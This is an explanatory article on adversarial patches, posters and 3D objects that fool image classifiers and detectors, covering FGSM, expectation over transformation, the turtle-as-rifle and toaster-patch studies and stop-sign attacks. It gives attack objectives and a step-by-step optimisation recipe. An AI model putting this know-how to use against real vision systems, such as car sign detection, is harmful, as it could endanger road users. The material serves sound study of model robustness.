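# Adversarial patches and posters that survive changes of view, and whether they look like their target class

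## Adversarial images, patches and posters

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed by optimisation, that makes an image classifier assign the wrong label. The best-known example is a sticker that makes classifiers label images "toaster". In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

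How can the sticker keep working when its size, tilt and brightness usually change from one photograph to the next? And does it work by looking like a toaster? Some researchers see toaster-like features in it and take them as a hint that machine and human vision use some of the same features. A sceptic can attribute the likeness to chance, to the selection of striking examples, and to viewers already knowing what the sticker is meant to be.

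### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, makes 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, using weights (its parameters) that it acquired in training, and ends with one score for each class it knows. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the classifiers in this literature, has 1,000 classes. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

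$$P(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classes therefore compete for probability. For example, an invented classifier with only three classes might give an image scores of 4 for banana, 1 for toaster and 0 for vase, which makes the probability of banana about 94%. If the toaster score rises to 7 and the others stay the same, toaster gets 95% and banana falls to about 5%, although the evidence for a banana is as strong as before. An attacker can therefore change the result by raising the toaster score enough, without hiding the banana.

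To raise a score, the attacker adapts the method used to train the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains that an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. The attacker calculates how each pixel value affects the loss, just as a trainer calculates how each weight affects it. This list of effects, one per pixel value, is the gradient with respect to the image. Increasing a pixel value raises the loss if its entry in the gradient is positive, and decreasing it raises the loss if the entry is negative.

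Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Their demonstration was a photograph of a panda. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the picture and gives the confidences as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The two photographs look identical. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file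 to store.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixel values. Imagine a scorer that multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01 and sums the products. If every value shifts by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, which is more than the toaster example above required. If the values shift by the same amount in random directions, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in this way.

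A pattern made this way need not look like anything. For a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the most damaging perturbation of a given size is a map of the signs of the classifier's weights. Adding it to the images raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% while leaving the digits readable. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues judged that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s. Elsayed and colleagues report that the panda perturbation also shows people no meaningful structure, even when magnified until it is visible. Since a pattern can fool a classifier without resembling a class, any resemblance found in patches has to be explained by something about patches.

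### Goals, access and transfer

The panda recipe is untargeted. It changes the picture to make the label "panda" less likely, without choosing "gibbon" as the replacement. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, here called the target class, and changes the picture to raise that label's probability, usually in many small steps with a fresh gradient at each. The toaster sticker is targeted, and the question of whether a pattern resembles its target arises mainly for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks can still do harm. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered stop signs and counted it as a safety risk when a classifier reported any other sign, even one they had not chosen.

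An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, and having them is called white-box access. The banana photograph is a white-box result, because VGG16 was one of the models that Brown and colleagues used to compute the sticker. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can only observe the model's outputs, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), defines the term. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means they compute the attack on a model they do have and then try it on the target model.

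Two reports differ on how well adversarial images transfer between models, though both are probably right. Goodfellow and colleagues describe models with different architectures and different training data that misclassify the same altered picture. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes a targeted image that fooled ResNet-50 with high confidence but that VGG-16 classified correctly, with similar results for other pairs of networks.

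Making a second model misclassify an image is easier than making it produce a chosen label, and an image optimised against a single network can depend on that network's peculiarities. Elsayed and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which optimising an image against several models at once made it much more likely to fool a model outside the set.

The effect of a sticker also depends on the type of model under attack. A classifier gives the whole image one label, so a sticker that makes "toaster" the highest-scoring class replaces the label "banana". An object detector labels each object it finds. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label their sticker "toaster" without changing the labels of other objects, which is a much smaller failure. A road-sign classifier needs the sign to be cropped out of the scene first, which Eykholt and colleagues did by hand. Success against a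 classifier therefore does not establish whether the attack would work in a car that has to find the sign itself.

### What the attacker controls, and what people can see

The panda attack requires the attacker to edit every pixel of the digital file just before the classifier receives it, which someone trying to fool a camera in a street cannot do. Eykholt and colleagues list the obstacles: the attacker cannot alter the background, a camera may not register very faint changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly.

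Small perturbations can survive being printed and photographed. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier, which got a large fraction of them wrong. The camera faced the page nearly head-on. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), call this set-up "approximately axis-aligned" and add that images made by the standard methods stop working once the viewpoint and lighting vary. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a later version of the experiment, which used six ImageNet pictures and an iPhone and limited the change in each pixel value to between 2 and 16 steps on a 255-step scale. The attack accounted for the printer and camera by computing the loss from the model's predictions for photographed printouts, and accuracy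 fell to zero in many cases. A changing view is a separate difficulty. The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern for its average success over many random views, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

Attacks on physical scenes differ in how much of the scene the attacker can change. Athalye and colleagues coloured the whole surface of a 3D-printed turtle, without changing its shape, so that a classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. To a person it still looks like a turtle. The researchers drew "rifle" at random from the available classes, so they did not choose it for any likeness to a turtle.

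An adversarial poster is a flat printed sheet, such as a full-size road sign, with the pattern over its whole surface. Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign poster still looks like a stop sign, and they call it "subtle" because the changes are faint. Their other method adds black and white stickers to parts of a real sign. The stickers are easy to see, but they are shaped like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. In both cases the attacker computes the pattern for one particular object.

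With a patch such as the toaster sticker, the attacker alters only the area the patch covers. The pattern is also universal, meaning that it works in many scenes without being recomputed for each, so a stranger could download and print it. The tradeoff is that people can see the patch. Brown and colleagues argue that this may matter little to an attacker, because many systems run without a person checking each image, and a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

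Whether something so conspicuous counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. Wiyatno and colleagues require that the input resemble a valid one to a human. Elsayed and colleagues reject the common belief that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition, and require only that someone designed the input to cause a mistake. Their definition is more useful here because it does not depend on what people see in the pattern.

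### What "looks like a toaster" can mean

In the strongest sense, unprompted recognition, a pattern looks like a toaster if a viewer who knows nothing about it calls it a toaster without being given a list of options.

Forced-choice agreement is a less demanding test, because the viewer has to pick from a list that includes the model's label. Guessing alone gives 50% agreement with two options and 10% with ten, so only agreement above those rates counts. Even that doesn't necessarily mean that anyone saw the target. In one condition of their experiment, Elsayed and colleagues showed people a picture of neither animal, such as an aeroplane, altered towards "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". A person can choose "dog" more often than "cat" while still seeing an aeroplane.

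The weakest sense is shared features: the pattern has colours, textures or parts in common with toasters, and perhaps with plenty of other things.

Suppose an optimiser produced a hypothetical patch, a disc of pale metallic grey with a soft highlight along one edge, two short dark bars near the middle and a smear of orange below them. It has the chrome, slots and glow of a toaster. But people shown the disc without explanation might well say "a wall socket", "a coat button" or "some sort of planet", and nobody might say "toaster". The disc would then share features with its target class without being recognised unprompted. Its score in a forced-choice test would depend on the other options. If they were "banana" and "spider", most viewers would probably choose "toaster". If they were "radiator", "harmonica" and "car grille", which are also metallic with dark gaps, viewers' choices could be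 spread across all four options.

The shared features also wouldn't show how the disc fools a classifier. The network might be responding to the chrome and the bars, in which case person and machine would be using the same cues, even though the person never thought of a toaster. Or the chrome might have no effect, and the network might be responding to a fine texture that nobody notices. To find out which, someone would have to remove one feature at a time and measure how the toaster score changes.

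Elsayed and colleagues write that the toaster sticker has features that "appear toaster-like to a human", and they offer this as a clue that attacks on machines might also influence people. They already knew that the sticker's target class was "toaster", and the passage doesn't report anyone identifying the sticker without knowing that.

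## Optimising an attack over many views

### The objection from moving cameras

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this protects the car. An altered sign might fool the car's software at one distance, but if the software takes a majority vote over recent frames, a few wrong frames do no harm.

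To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the photographs to the sign and altered each one with three standard attacks. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the sheets were small, these distances stood in for a few metres from a real sign. The model was YOLO, a widely used object detector. They counted only the signs that YOLO recognised when unaltered and missed when it received the altered file directly. The destruction rate is the share of those signs that YOLO recognised again in a photograph of the altered printout. For an attack that repeats the panda recipe in small steps, the rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. For L-BFGS, an attack that searches for a small change that still fools the model, it rose from 51% to 93%.

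Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one drive, YOLO labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and "stop sign" in all the others. They thought even those two errors were probably ordinary mistakes caused by low resolution.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections to prevent. The attack on YOLO also targeted the detector's whole output, including the positions of the boxes it draws around objects, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They tested angle in only one small experiment, in which YOLO labelled an altered sign "toilet" from a single angle at about 20 centimetres. Attacks also sometimes worked better from further away. For one-step patterns computed against a road-sign classifier,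 the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, probably because those patterns were coarser and so easier to pick up at a distance.

More importantly, nobody had designed these attacks to survive movement. Lu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could. They wrote that a method for doing so should reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns, but that if it was impossible, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical effect.

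### Averaging over views

Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so this enlargement widens the picture by about 0.6 of a pixel. Such images are probably fragile because the tiny changes add up only while each one lines up with the gradient at its own pixel. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so some of the changes cancel.

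Athalye's remedy, which he developed with several co-authors, was expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues define a distribution $T$ of random transformations (rotations, shifts, changes of size or brightness and so on) and look for the altered picture $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda \, d_{LAB}\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

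Here $x$ is the original picture, $t$ is one random transformation, $t(x')$ is what the classifier receives, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over $T$. The first term inside the brackets rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible change, measured as the distance between the transformed original and the transformed attack in the LAB colour space. LAB describes each colour by its lightness and two colour axes, and distances in it roughly match how different two colours look to a person. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern that fools the classifier less often.

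Imagine two patterns and only two views, head-on and turned by 20 degrees. Pattern A gives the target a probability of 0.99 head-on and 0.02 at 20 degrees. Pattern B gives it 0.80 in both views. An attacker who looks only at the head-on view would choose A. Leaving the penalty aside, EOT compares the mean logarithms:

| | Head-on | At 20 degrees | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | log 0.99 ≈ −0.01 | log 0.02 ≈ −3.91 | −1.96 |
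| Pattern B | log 0.80 ≈ −0.22 | log 0.80 ≈ −0.22 | −0.22 |

B wins easily. It would also win on the plain mean of the probabilities, 0.80 against about 0.51, so this example doesn't show why the logarithm is used. The logarithm matters for a pattern that gives 0.99 in nine views and 0.001 in a tenth. Its mean probability is 0.89, which beats a pattern that gives 0.80 in all ten. But its mean log-probability is −0.70, well below the other pattern's −0.22. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a single view where the pattern fails lowers the mean sharply.

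The logarithm also gives more weight to views where the pattern fails. With the softmax, the derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to its score is one minus the target's probability. For pattern A that is 0.01 head-on and 0.98 at 20 degrees, so the next update depends almost entirely on the 20-degree view.

### One step of the algorithm

Nobody can calculate the mean over infinitely many views exactly, so the attacker estimates it from a sample. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, works through a small case in code, where the aim is to make a picture of a cat pass for guacamole at any rotation up to 45 degrees either way. One step goes like this:

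1. Draw ten random rotations.
2. Apply each of them to the current version of the picture.
3. Run the classifier on the ten rotated copies and calculate the log-probability of "guacamole" for each.
4. Trace each result back through the classifier and the rotation to the pixels of the unrotated picture. This gives ten gradients, one per copy. Average them.
5. Change the pixel values by a small amount in the direction of the average.
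6. Clip the result. Any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original goes back to that limit, and no value may go below black or above white.

The guide repeats this 300 times, with new rotations each time. Instead of the LAB penalty, it uses the simpler clipping limit to keep the change small. The gradient of a mean equals the mean of the gradients, so averaging over ten sampled rotations gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient averaged over all rotations. If the gradient for one rotation would brighten a pixel and the gradient for another would darken it, the two cancel, so the changes that remain are those that help in most of the views.

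An attack optimised against a fixed set of transformations can fail on the ones in between, so it helps to draw new transformations at every step. In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a cat picture pass for an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. The ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. Optimising against the five whole-number zoom levels produced a picture that worked at those levels but failed between them. Only random sampling from the whole range produced a picture that worked throughout.

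### From a flat picture to a turtle

For a flat picture, a rotation or a change of brightness is easy to write as a formula. A solid object is harder, because turning a turtle, for example, hides some parts of it, reveals others and foreshortens the rest. The attacker also needs a gradient that goes back through the 3D renderer, the complicated program that draws the object from a chosen viewpoint.

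Athalye and colleagues optimise the texture, the flat image that the renderer wraps around the object. Once the pose is fixed, the drawing becomes simple. Each pixel of the rendered picture shows a definite spot on the texture, or else it shows the background. Its colour is then a weighted sum of a few texture pixels, possibly plus a constant. If $x$ is the list of all texture values, the whole rendered picture is

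$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where $M$ is a matrix of weights, almost all of them zero, and $b$ contains everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. The relation between pose and picture is highly non-linear, but that doesn't matter here, because the attacker is not optimising the pose. The ordinary renderer works out which spot appears where, and the attacker reads $M$ off from that.

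Computing the gradient for the texture is then easy too. Suppose a pixel in the rendered picture is half of texture pixel 17 and half of texture pixel 18, and the classifier's gradient at the rendered pixel is 4. Each texture pixel receives a gradient of 2 from it. Parts of the turtle that face away from the camera receive no gradient in that pose, only in poses that show them. Every sampled pose has its own $M$ and $b$, and the attacker averages over poses as before. The same form can also represent brighter light, or a printer that makes everything too red, by multiplying the colour values and adding to them.

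### How often it worked

Athalye and colleagues ran three kinds of test, each with its own ranges of transformations. In all three, they attacked Inception v3 with white-box access and chose the target classes at random. The table gives colours and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and distances and shifts for the 3D objects in the renderer's units.

| Transformation | Flat images | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
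|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Shift | any that keeps the image in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | none | plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel | plain colour, 0.1 to 1.0 per channel |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | none | −0.15 to 0.15 |
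| Brightness, multiplied | none | none | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Error in each colour channel | none | none | −0.15 to 0.15 added, 0.7 to 1.3 multiplied |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | none | 0 to 0.1 |

For the flat images, Athalye and colleagues used the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They computed one altered version of each and tested it under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the altered image was classified as the target class in 96.4% of them. In an October 2017 draft, they report that the least successful image reached 80.1%.

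For the simulated objects, the researchers computed 200 textures and rendered each in 100 random poses. The mean success rate was 83.4%. The October draft, with 100 textures and a mean of 84.0%, reports success rates for individual objects from 0% to 100%, with most near the top and a long tail of poor results. In both simulated tests, the random views came from the same ranges used in the optimisation, so the percentages measure how well EOT works within those ranges, not whether a real camera would stay within them.

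To find out, they had two objects printed in colour, a turtle with "rifle" as its target and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each:

| | Target class | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 (rifle) | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 (espresso) | 31 | 10 |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. The 3D printer reproduced colours badly, but the attack still worked because the researchers had included colour errors among the transformations. They chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving the camera up and down, not by drawing them at random. Two objects are also too few to show whether the difference between 82 and 59 is luck or reflects the shapes and targets.

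LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the group's public announcement, states that the classifier labels the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint". The paper reports that label in 82 of 100 photographs. That is still enough to defeat the defence Lu and colleagues had in mind, because if the photographs were frames of a video, a majority vote would return "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

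### What the reply left open

The turtle largely resolves the objection about angles, but the evidence on distance is weaker. For the 3D objects, the farthest camera position in the range is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. The two distances in the A4 experiment differ by a factor of three, and a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range. The oil-filter cat worked across a fivefold zoom, but it was a flat picture.

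Lu's group also objected that all this work concerned classifiers. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original photographs and videos of stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had altered to fool a road-sign classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Cropping probably explains this. Cutting a sign out neatly and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and slant, whereas a detector draws its own box, often a little off-centre, and the pattern has to survive that too.

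By December three of the same researchers had a working attack on detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed the approach to real stop signs, marked the sign's outline by hand in each training frame and lowered Faster R-CNN's mean "stop sign" score over all the frames. This is the same idea as EOT, but with filmed views instead of simulated ones. The attack worked on new videos when they inserted the pattern digitally, but the pattern had to be conspicuous. When they printed three versions and drove past them, the two milder ones fooled the detector only occasionally and the most extreme one did much better. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described posters and stickers that also made a detector miss a stop sign from varying distances and angles.

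### Why wider ranges need larger changes

Athalye and colleagues also report that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation. An image needs less change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifts and resizing together, and 3D objects generally need more than flat pictures. This is because the attack averages over views that all share one set of pixels. An attacker targeting a single view can use the whole permitted change to raise the target's score in that view. Some of those changes do nothing in other views or lower the score there, so averaging over many views removes them. The remaining changes are less efficient in each view, so the attacker needs a stronger pattern. Athalye's coding guide allows a change of 2/255 per pixel value for the ordinary guacamole attack and 8/255 for the one that survives rotation, but he chose those limits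 himself and didn't look for the smallest that would work.

A pattern optimised over many views can still fail on new ones if the permitted change is too small. Lu and colleagues used frames from several videos to compute patterns that would hide one person's face from a face detector. A faint pattern hid all 60 faces in the training frames, but the detector still found 16 of 20 in new frames. A strong pattern also hid all 60, and the detector found only 1 of the 20 in new frames. The faint pattern had fitted the training views, much as the picture optimised at five zoom levels had fitted those five.

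Some transformations are too destructive for any pattern to survive. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of one that replaces every pixel with a random value. This erases everything the attacker did to the picture, so there is nothing to optimise.

EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of views, because its objective contains no term for views the attacker never sampled. A pattern optimised for rotations up to 22.5 degrees may or may not work at 40 degrees, and you can't tell which from its success rate within the range. In practice, a rough guess at the conditions can be enough. The printed turtle was classified as a rifle in photographs with very different lighting, although the simulation used only plain backgrounds and simple brightness changes. For attackers who don't know how their pattern will be altered, *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) recommends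 training on random mixtures of changes to the image's geometry, colour and frequency content. It reports that the results carry over well to many changes not used in training, though these tests don't guarantee success against other changes.

An attack that works well on average can still fail under some transformations within the range. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) gives more weight to the transformations under which the attack is doing worst. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, this beat EOT's plain average by 4.31% with random transformations and by 8.22% with a fixed set, averaged over four models. The gain may not carry over to other settings. For detectors, Lu and colleagues tried lowering the highest stop-sign score instead of the mean, and found that lowering the mean worked slightly better.

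### When the turtle is not a rifle

Lu and colleagues had predicted that a pattern robust to viewpoint would reveal something about how networks represent things. In October they restated this as a puzzle. If one pattern keeps producing an error over a range of angles and distances, the network's errors must be organised by viewpoint, and they asked how that could happen. One answer they considered was training, since a network that learns from photographs of objects at many angles might also make errors that hold across angles. They thought this explanation would need strong evidence and preferred a simpler one, that cropping had removed the differences between views. However, cropping can't explain the turtle, because it can't turn a view from below into a view from above.

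The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of its 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. Athalye and colleagues noticed that the other wrong labels were often close in meaning to the target. After "rifle", the most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". When the baseball wasn't labelled "espresso", it was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

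When the texture fails to produce the label "rifle", the classifier tends to choose another gun class, so the texture doesn't seem to be specific to "rifle". This fits the idea that the pattern activates features in the network that several gun classes share, and that the view then determines which of those classes scores highest.

The near misses don't show that the turtle's shell looks even a bit like a gun. A classifier calculates its scores for "rifle" and "revolver" from the same internal features, and it probably gives those features similar weights for both, since the two kinds of object look alike in the training photographs. A pattern that raises one score will then tend to raise the other, even if no person could see a gun in it. Some near misses may also come from objects being photographed together. A holster doesn't look much like a rifle, nor a bakery like a cup of espresso,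 but they may well appear in the same photographs. It is also unclear whether robustness has anything to do with the near misses, because an ordinary attack that works from one viewpoint might produce the same ones when it fails. Finding out would require a side-by-side comparison of the two kinds of attack.

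## The toaster patch: how it was made and what it did

Athalye and colleagues' turtle had to keep looking like a turtle, which limited how far its colours could change. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement later in 2017. Their patch replaces whatever it covers, and its pixels can take any colour.

### Pasting a patch into photographs

The method uses an operation that Brown and colleagues call the patch application operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, a photograph $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation combined with a change of size. It transforms the patch and then pastes the result into the photograph at $l$. A mask sets the outline of the patch, which can have any shape, and the pixels outside the outline keep their original values. The attacker looks for the patch

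$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the target class, $X$ is a set of training photographs, and $T$ and $L$ are the distributions of transformations and locations. This is expectation over transformation with two changes. The penalty for visible differences has gone, and the mean now runs over photographs and locations as well as transformations.

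Training works as before, except that the attacker pastes the patch into several photographs, each time at a random place, size and angle. The picture has the form $Mp + b$, like the rendered turtle, but $b$ now contains the photograph around the patch. The gradient therefore reaches the patch in the same way.

Averaging over many photographs makes the patch universal. Training on the banana photograph alone could produce a pattern that works only next to that banana. Over many photographs, effects that depend on one background tend to cancel, and what remains raises the toaster score in almost any scene. The logarithm also helps, because it gives more weight to scenes where another object still scores higher than the toaster. Other researchers had already found universal perturbations, but those changed every pixel, and nobody had shown them working on physical scenes.

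The objective rewards only a high probability for the label "toaster", so any resemblance to a toaster is a by-product.

### A contest with a photograph of a toaster

Brown and colleagues compared four things to paste into a picture:

- a patch trained jointly on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), with its success averaged over the same five
- a patch trained and tested on a single classifier
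- a patch trained on four of the classifiers and tested on the fifth, which makes it a black-box attack
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control

They tested each at a range of sizes, pasting it at random places in 400 randomly chosen test images per size and counting how often it produced the target label. All three computed patches were far more effective than the picture of the toaster. The paper gives the success rates only as curves. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reads the curves as showing that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image to work about 90% of the time.

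To a person, the control, a picture of a toaster, looks more like a toaster than the sticker does, yet it changes the classifier's label much less often. Looking like a toaster is therefore not enough, and the sticker must supply something that an ordinary toaster lacks. That could be toaster features in a stronger or denser form, or patterns that mean nothing to people. The comparison doesn't show which. It also slightly favoured the patches, since an optimiser had tuned them for this task and nobody had tuned the picture. A harder control would try thousands of toaster photographs and keep the one that fooled the classifiers most often.

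A patch that has to produce one chosen label, on an unfamiliar model and in any scene, must be much larger than a change made for a single picture. Brown and colleagues point to work by Su and colleagues, who fooled a classifier on most of the pictures they tried by changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 picture, about 0.1% of its area. Su and colleagues chose the pixel separately for each picture and accepted any wrong label.

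### The printed sticker

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the five-model patch on a standard colour printer. The sticker made VGG16 label the table "toaster", with the banana and the notebook still in view. This shows that the pattern can survive being printed and photographed, but the test used only one tabletop, and VGG16 was one of the models used to train the patch.

The paper includes a printable copy of the sticker, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. This limit probably comes from the rotations used in training.

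Brown and colleagues also tried the printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party phone app for recognising images. The patch worked only some of the time, and only when it filled a significant part of the picture, more than it did in the banana photograph. They suggest that printing may be the cause, because they hadn't optimised the colours for a printer. But the app test involved both an unfamiliar model and a printed patch, while the test on the fifth classifier involved only digital pasting, so it's hard to know whether the model or the printing made the patch less effective.

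### A smaller patch that never leaves the computer

Karmon and colleagues asked how small a visible patch could be if it didn't have to work in print. They used a 42 by 42 pixel square in a 299 by 299 pixel image, about 2% of the area, and placed it so that it didn't cover the main object. They also used a different training objective, which works on the scores before the softmax. Each step raises the target's score and lowers the score of whichever label currently scores highest.

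Karmon and colleagues tried two rules for the patch's colours. One kept pixel values within the range of a real picture. The other let values go outside that range, which the researchers compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No printer could reproduce a patch with such values.

Patches computed for one picture and one position worked well but were extremely fragile. With unrestricted pixel values, 91% of the attempts made the target the top label, but moving the patch by a single pixel brought the original label back with high confidence. Karmon and colleagues then drew a random photograph and a random position at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and obtained patches that worked on photographs outside the training set. They made these for 14 target classes and put each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images:

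| Pixel values | Target is the top label | Target has at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range of a real picture | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Unrestricted | 89% | 43% |

These patches cover about a fifth of the area that the toaster patch needs to work reliably. However, they stay upright and at a fixed size, and Karmon and colleagues tested them only on Inception v3, the model used to compute them. The comparison suggests that the toaster patch needs much of its size to keep working when rotated and rescaled, although the two groups measured success differently.

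Success also depended heavily on both the target class and the class of the object in the photograph. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 0.98, while the "volcano" patch gave its target only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can easily supply the local detail that marks a baseball, whereas a volcano depends on its overall shape. On photographs of academic gowns, "baseball" averaged only 0.18 and no other target got above 0.02. Brown and colleagues' choice of "toaster" may therefore have raised or lowered their success rate, and the rate for one target class is a poor guide to the rates for others.

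### Is the patch more salient than a real object?

A photograph in ImageNet may show several things, but only one label counts as correct. Brown and colleagues believe that a network trained on such pictures learns to detect the most "salient" item, and that their patch determines the network's answer because it is much more salient to the network than objects in the real world.

The idea that the patch is salient explains why the network stops labeling the banana as a banana, even though it is still in plain view. But if "salient" means only that the patch raises the toaster score more than a real toaster would, the idea mostly restates the result, which is that the toaster class outscored the banana class. It explains more if "salient" means that the network bases its decision mostly on the patch, which researchers can check separately.

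Karmon and colleagues tested whether the network's error was concentrated in the patch. They took 2,800 patched pictures and altered each whole image in small gradient steps until the classifier returned to the original label. They then added up how much each pixel had changed and found the 42 by 42 square with the most change. That square should usually overlap the patch if the error is concentrated there, but it almost never did. For patches with realistic colours, the overlap was 5.4% when they ranked squares by total change and 0.6% when they ranked them by the largest single change. For unrestricted patches, the figures were 0.15% and 0.4%. In one example, where the patch had made the classifier label a sports car an "iPod", the corrections strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch.

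A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. Three of the four figures are below that, and the fourth is only twice as high.

This counts against the strong version of the saliency explanation, but the test finds where small changes most easily restore the right label, which needn't be where the wrong one came from. Each patch was trained to work across many scenes, so changing its pixels slightly may help much less than making the car more car-like. A blunter test is to cover the patch completely, which leaves an ordinary photograph with a blank square in it. A classifier will usually label that photograph correctly, so the error depends on the patch even though the gradients don't highlight it.

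### The same idea in an object detector

Brown and colleagues predicted that their sticker would not change the labels a detector gives to other objects, because a detector can label each object separately.

Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that seems to refute this. It makes YOLOv3, a version of the YOLO detector, miss objects elsewhere in the picture that the patch doesn't touch. The method closely follows that of Brown and colleagues, with random positions, sizes, brightness and slight rotations, but it maximises the detector's loss on the objects that are really there and has no target class. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a picture 416 pixels wide, or roughly 4% to 8% of the area.

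They measured the damage by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding the right objects in the right places and penalises false alarms. It depends on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. They also ran DPatch, an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which pulls the detector towards a chosen label at the position of the patch. In the original version of DPatch the pixel values could exceed what any picture can contain, so Lee and Kolter limited them to the normal range here:

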